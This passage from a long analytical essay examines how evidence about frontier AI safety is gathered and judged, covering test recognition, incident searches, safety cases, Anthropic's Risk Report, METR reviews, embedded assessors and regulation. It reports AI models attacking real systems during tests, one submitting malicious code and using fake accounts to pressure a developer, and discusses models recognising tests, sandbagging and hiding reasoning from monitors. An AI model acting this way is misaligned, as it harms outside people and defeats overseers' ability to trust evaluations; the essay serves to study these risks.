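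Suppose the model in the 500-trial example recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 50 trials provide any information about its behaviour outside tests, and the bound again rises from 0.6% to about 6%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound, and running more of the same kind doesn't help. The tester usually doesn't know what percentage the model recognises.

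A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how hard such results are to interpret. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it.

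When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. Both would lower the attack rate in the replay, so the rate alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

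Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone. The institute checked this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, which weakens this explanation for the attacks, although the model may not have believed the institute.

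### Searching the records

Companies can also look at what their models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests.

The testers had told the models, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found these cases and how it missed another:

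1. Staff used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. They found three incidents.
2. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, they discovered a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

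The last search is much better evidence than the first. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and an undiscovered incident of a different kind might be harder to spot.

### AI safety cases and their critics

Since no single test is enough, researchers proposed in 2024 that developers combine their evidence in safety cases, as nuclear engineers do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a safety case could use:

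- **Inability:** the model can't cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but the protections around it would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one, but it won't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The UK institute took up the idea as a research programme and published outlines of an inability argument for cyberattacks and a control argument.

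Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for justifying the release of a finished model, and compare them with the case for an aircraft engine. The engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They also test it, for instance by checking what happens when it hits a bird, but nobody argues that it is safe merely because it hasn't crashed in tests. AI safety cases too often amount to the claim that the developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one published outline for offering test evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

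The obvious defence is that engine designers know roughly what a design change will do, whereas AI developers often learn what a change in training did only by testing the result. Feakins and colleagues consider and reject a version of this defence, that advanced AI is too new for the old methods. Developers do make early decisions that affect safety. They can, for example, limit a model's knowledge of weapons by changing what it learns from, and they can consider, before building a new kind of model, whether it will make the model's reasoning harder to follow. A safety case should explain these decisions, but nobody can yet predict a trained model's behaviour from them the way an engineer predicts the strength of a fan blade.

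Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. He thinks writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They share his underlying worry about what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a safety case exists only to approve a decision somebody has already made, as the Nimrod's did.

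OpenAI has moved the work earlier, to the training stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) can continue. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases.

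The guidelines contain some good protections against paper safety. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for holes in the argument, independently estimate the risk, and write a dissenting report. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can stop the run. At least one person outside the team would therefore have to read the case closely, which QinetiQ's adviser never did for the Nimrod. But the dissenter and the senior leaders all work for OpenAI.

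### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The most detailed public argument of this kind is Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns two models as they stood on 15 July: Mythos 5 and an unreleased, somewhat more capable "Model 2" that only Anthropic's staff use. The main worry is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could use that access to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting safety research or planting a weakness in code. The company considers eight such pathways.

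Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if there is reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears in a broad range of situations, so that tests ought to reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions that tests could miss. The risk from the eight pathways is then a sum:

> risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Each term is a product:

> chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

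These equations are true by definition. The difficulty lies in estimating the terms, which is what most of the eight claims are for:

| | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without detection | In tests they are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour so far has mostly served the task at hand and has not been catastrophic |
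| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments in training models to misbehave, the training process, and an alignment assessment |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker forms of the same arguments, and the models' limited ability to carry out a complicated plan |
| 5 | The company is likely to limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would need many attempts, and staff would probably notice one |
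| 6 | It is somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Some of the same protections, with much less confidence |
| 7 | The eight pathways are a sufficient list | Staff tried to think of every serious route to catastrophe |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting a hidden flaw in a model is difficult, and few people would have a motive |

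The estimates are hard to multiply because they are in words. If "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 1%, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means that the company would prevent 70% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.3% of the full harm. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%, more than seven times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and whether either result counts as "low" is a value judgment.

### How the claims depend on each other

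Most of the argument depends on claim 1. Anthropic often reasons that because it has seen no sign of some kind of misalignment, that kind is probably rare. This reasoning holds only if a misaligned model couldn't hide the signs. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Two of the four reasons for claim 3, the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment, could also fail together, because a model that hides its misalignment would look good on both. Suppose the prior chance that a model is misaligned is 10%, and that each line of evidence would look clean 20% of the time if the model were misaligned and always if it weren't. Two clean results would lower the chance of misalignment to about 0.4% if the two lines of evidence fail independently, but only to about 2% if they always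 fail together, because the second would then add no information.

The evidence for claim 1 is a set of tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately do badly on them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts the value of the evidence for it. Anthropic also disclosed that some training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. If graders reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out the parts that look bad, and written reasoning is one of the main places Anthropic looks for signs of misalignment.

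Claim 5 assumes that a model would have to make many attempts. If staff have a 50% chance of catching each attempt, and the chances are independent, the chance that ten attempts all escape notice is about one in a thousand. But if all ten happen where nobody is looking, staff could miss them as easily as they could miss one. Knight and Leveson found that failures were also not independent in programs written separately. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice Claude's break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts, and even that review missed a set.

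Mowshowitz's most interesting objection is to claim 7. Anthropic chose eight pathways and then developed answers to each. Even if good, those answers are weak evidence about dangers nobody has thought of, much as a student's marks on questions seen in advance are weak evidence about their knowledge of the rest of the subject. Anthropic's scenario also leaves out honest mistakes and careless work, which Mowshowitz thinks did much of the damage in the recent incidents at OpenAI.

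Claim 2, on known misalignment, was made in August, before Anthropic had assessed some important evidence. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of runs, and on 9 September Anthropic was still only planning to assess the transcripts.

Unusually, Anthropic's report includes an assessment by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment in particular. This is a sensible criticism, but a review by Claude can't be independent evidence about whether Claude is misaligned. Despite these complaints, Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had published the report and revealed alarming details it could have withheld.

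### From "very low" to "low"

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's claims still pointed to "very low", but that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

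The two explanations are consistent if the incidents made Anthropic doubt its own methods. Such doubt would be reasonable. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but companies had believed that their tests were isolated from the internet and that they would notice if something went wrong. If either belief was wrong, finding nothing was weaker evidence than it seemed. Anthropic did not publish a rule for how much doubt should change the rating, so another company with the same evidence could have kept "very low" or chosen "moderate".

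### METR's review of October 2026

On 20 October METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

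They were much more critical of the argument itself. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism because, if the methods would give the same result at a higher risk, that result is not evidence that the risk is low, even if it is.

Of Clymer's four kinds of argument, METR therefore relied mostly on inability, while Anthropic also relied heavily on trustworthiness and control. An argument from trustworthiness may still hold for more capable successors if the training still works, but an argument from inability weakens with each new release. By November Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.2. Inability is also hard to establish, as METR found in June when its tests could not put a limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

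The reviewers worked under fairly tight terms. They saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but based their review on that document alone, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of it or to veto publication altogether. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after hearing its comments but did not change any conclusions. (Anthropic has since announced broader access for METR's staff, on different terms.)

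The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could not have discovered this.

This review is hardly flattering, and there's no sign that the veto distorted it. A veto is more of a problem when people look at many reviews together. If companies published only the favourable ones, readers couldn't tell how many unfavourable reviews were missing, just as psychologists couldn't tell how many null results were missing when their journals printed only significant ones.

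### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on a different danger, that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic's case relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answers too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research, well before it automated the work completely.

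METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that this risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response, and METR published its reviews of both versions so readers could see what had changed.

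In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the same danger in the August report, this time with extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic had changed the wording of that threshold in the August report and disclosed the change. A threshold written years in advance may well need correcting. Mowshowitz accepts this but wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is close to breaking it, since people under pressure to release a model will easily find reasons to dismiss the old rule. Psychologists began registering their hypotheses in advance to guard against the same temptation.

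For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to list which kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and readers can't examine it to see whether they agree with METR's.

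## Attempts to agree on a common standard, 2024–2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish the thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each company could choose its own thresholds and tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that 12 leading companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. That year, developers averaged 40 out of 100 on a Stanford index of how much they disclose about their models. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on. Researchers, companies and legislators have since tried several ways to agree on what counts as adequate evidence.

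### Three tiers of disclosure

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed starting with scientific papers. NeurIPS would ask authors to list every safety claim they make, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and put each claim in one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Publishing the evidence creates no serious risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that anyone can rerun the test | Whatever the results support |
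| 2. Controlled | Publishing would be dangerous, but a confidential panel can look | Private access for the panel, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| 3. Restricted | Not even a confidential panel can look | A statement of the claim and of why the evidence is closed | Background only, never that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

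The third tier is the most original part of the proposal. It allows authors to keep their evidence secret only if they drop the conclusion that made the paper important.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper reports that safety training raised refusals on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%, and everything behind that finding is published. It also claims that the model stays below a danger threshold for weapons, and a panel sees the 2,400 prompts behind that claim. As background, it mentions 90 days of monitoring without an escalating incident.

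By its own account, the evaluation behind the weapons claim did not estimate how often the AI judge scored answers wrongly, or control for the model recognising the test. A good panel would object, but the tiers set no limit on how large such an error may be. They specify who must see the evidence and leave reviewers to decide how much is enough.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. The first is that safety-sensitive evidence can't be released. They reply that confidential review is routine elsewhere, such as when ethics boards examine patients' records. Another is that a test result may not carry over to real use. Their rule about stating the conditions doesn't remove that uncertainty, but it lets readers see where it enters. Critics also fear that companies would capture the panel or that secrets would leak. In response, they propose fixed terms, access logs, and a ban on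 reviewers who have worked with the authors in the past five years.

The remaining two objections, that companies may not need a conference's approval and that strict rules may drive them away, are harder to answer together. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that refusing to show evidence even in confidence is itself informative. But OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, and Anthropic published its Risk Report, without going through a conference. The rules would improve the papers that companies choose to submit, but would not affect many of the documents used to make release decisions. The confidential panel would also take at most five papers a year at first.

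### Public evidence or structured arguments

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about verifying and auditing too soon. Cotra works at METR, which does some of that verifying. The argument concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems:

1. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to turn out false, and most of what companies publish about this risk is not.
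2. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.
3. Before anyone can write a standard, people need to know how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.
4. Outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence, by forming hypotheses and looking for ways to test them, and should publish as much of it as they can.

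Cotra expects three groups to benefit when companies publish their methods. Companies learn about each other's methods mainly this way, because sharing them privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

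The safety cases that OpenAI began to require for its training runs start from the conclusion that a system is safe enough and work back to the evidence needed to support it. Cotra's investigator instead starts from a question and may finish without a verdict. A company deciding whether to continue a training run can't wait indefinitely for a verdict, which is a strong reason to want safety cases. They also help critics see which claims to challenge. Because Anthropic set out its Risk Report claim by claim, Mowshowitz could identify the claim that most of the others depended on.

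Cotra worries that a neat structure makes weak evidence look stronger. The history of calculus partly supports the argument, since mathematicians had Abel's counterexample long before they could define uniform convergence. But the two approaches can coexist, as Feakins and colleagues, who defend proper safety cases, also want developers to gather evidence from the start. The larger disagreement is about the audience. OpenAI's safety cases go first to its own senior leaders, whereas Cotra wants evidence that an outside scientist can read and interpret differently.

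Even METR falls short of this ideal. Its report on the break-in at Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts and code its investigators used.

### Assessors inside the companies

Much of the evidence Cotra wants exists only inside companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested just the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The extent of that damage would depend partly on the company's monitoring, which nobody can examine by prompting the model.

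In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

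Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December.

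The terms are nevertheless better than some that evaluators accepted earlier in the year. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. In September, when METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. For METR's October review of the Risk Report, Anthropic had a veto but did not use it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

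| Assessment | The company's power over publication | What the assessor can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the text | That approval was necessary |
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic could review and edit the text | That Anthropic had this opportunity |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Whether it did so, and whether findings depended on the missing material |
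| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | What access it asked for and didn't get, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most awkward term, because a main reason for putting assessors inside a company was to examine models before release. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them, but outsiders will learn only about models that have already been released.

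A different restriction prevents Apollo Research from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule stops office rumours from being reported as findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish unwelcome testimony.

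Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme because the company started it voluntarily, but finds that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence.

### What METR found and what Anthropic redacted

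METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what this kind of access can achieve. METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's development of better AI. If the speed-up is large, each generation of models could arrive before anyone has finished checking the previous one.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

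The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, that composite rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That figure depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader can't easily tell from the benchmarks alone whether progress sped up slightly or nearly tripled in pace. METR's team also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

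Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material includes Anthropic's analysis of bottlenecks. METR was able to publish its conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but readers have to trust that it looked in the right places. AP (2026) also dropped some of the headline finding's qualifications. It reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds broader than a result about well-specified tasks.

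Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them with the company's argument that the details could help competitors. This concern is serious because faster competitors could themselves increase the danger, but outsiders can't assess it without seeing the details. METR did not endorse the company's argument, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

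The assessment revealed a more precise estimate than Anthropic's own report had given. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but many readers would have assumed a smaller number.

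### METR's independence

Readers who can't see the evidence have to judge whether to trust the people who assessed it. SE Gyges challenged METR's independence in September 2026, before METR's closer work with Anthropic became public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. That rules out the simplest conflict of interest, but an organisation that studies unreleased models still needs companies to give it access, and a company can decline to invite a harsh critic back.

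METR's three reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports all accepted the company's conclusion about risk, though METR severely criticised the company's evidence. A sceptic could take the repeated agreement as a sign that METR was anxious to please Anthropic. The criticism suggests otherwise, and METR may have agreed simply because the risk was low.

Disclosing METR's terms can't settle the matter, because readers learn what pressure METR was under but not how it responded. A second assessor with the same access and different personal ties would help more. Several programs by different people checked the Riemann proof, whereas readers of the November assessment have one team's interpretation of the redacted material. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, a remedy Mowshowitz supports. Legislators could then read the evidence even if the public could not.

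### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate such models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set out these methods. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, adds some detail. A company that signs it defines tiers of risk, decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision.

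California's SB 53, also from 2025, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much third parties were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

None of the three specifies how much evidence is enough, and the numbers they contain serve other purposes. The training threshold determines which models qualify. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no figure for how unlikely such an incident must be or how confident a developer must be before release.

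OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both the California law and the European code, shows how one developer uses this freedom. It describes capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. Whether a model has reached a tier depends on test results and on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate. OpenAI has not yet developed tiers for harmful manipulation.

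Parts of OpenAI's framework are stricter than this suggests. OpenAI treats a model's result in a one-off test as a lower bound on what it can do, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But another company could write a framework without either rule.

Regulators can make vague legal wording specific. The FDA interpreted the undefined term "well-controlled" in the 1962 drug law as a demand for randomised trials, which it could enforce because companies needed its approval. The European Commission's position is comparable but weaker. It can demand information from a company, evaluate a model itself, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own framework, which encourages developers to keep their promises but also discourages them from promising too much.

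### Who has to prove what

These rules reflect a dispute about what governments should do before the evidence is in. In July 2025, twenty computer scientists and policy scholars argued in *Science* for evidence-based AI policy, in which governments act on scientific understanding and choose policies that produce more of it. Without evidence, a legislature can easily regulate the wrong thing. Limits based on the computing power used to train a model may burden a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. The legislature may also overlook a better target, such as the sale of materials for biological weapons. Screening those sales protects people whether the buyer learned from an AI model, a search engine or a textbook.

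The group also proposes that governments agree in advance how they will respond if particular evidence appears. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect none at all can both accept such a rule, because each side thinks the other will be proved wrong. In the meantime, governments would encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, collect reports of harm, and protect outside researchers from legal action.

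Earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did by calling for more research. They also argued that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and harms that have never happened leave no record. If governments wait for strong evidence of every danger, they will neglect the dangers that are hardest to study, however serious those are.

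Perhaps the most troubling part of their case is that if a government may regulate only after someone shows that models are dangerous, a company with access to the relevant evidence benefits from not looking for it. The 1962 drug law reverses that incentive.

A simple calculation shows what a high standard of proof implies. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real and there is no rule, society loses *H*. If it isn't real, an unnecessary rule costs *C*. Then:

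1. The expected loss from doing nothing is *pH*.
2. The expected loss from an unnecessary rule is (1 − *p*)*C*.
3. Acting is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as the unnecessary rule, acting makes sense once *p* exceeds 1%. Someone who insists on 95% certainty before acting is in effect treating the unnecessary rule as 19 times worse than the harm. Few people would accept that for a catastrophe. But the calculation depends on the values of *p* and *H*, and without evidence people can choose numbers that justify almost any rule. It also assumes that the rule works.

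The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. The *Science* paper also mentions the tobacco companies, and Casper and colleagues want early regulation to concentrate on finding and studying risks. Rules that require disclosure or protect researchers have a small *C*, so they need little prior evidence, and they help people estimate *p*. The dispute is sharper over expensive measures such as banning a model's release, where someone has to decide whether missing evidence should count against the company that wants to release it or the government that wants to stop it.
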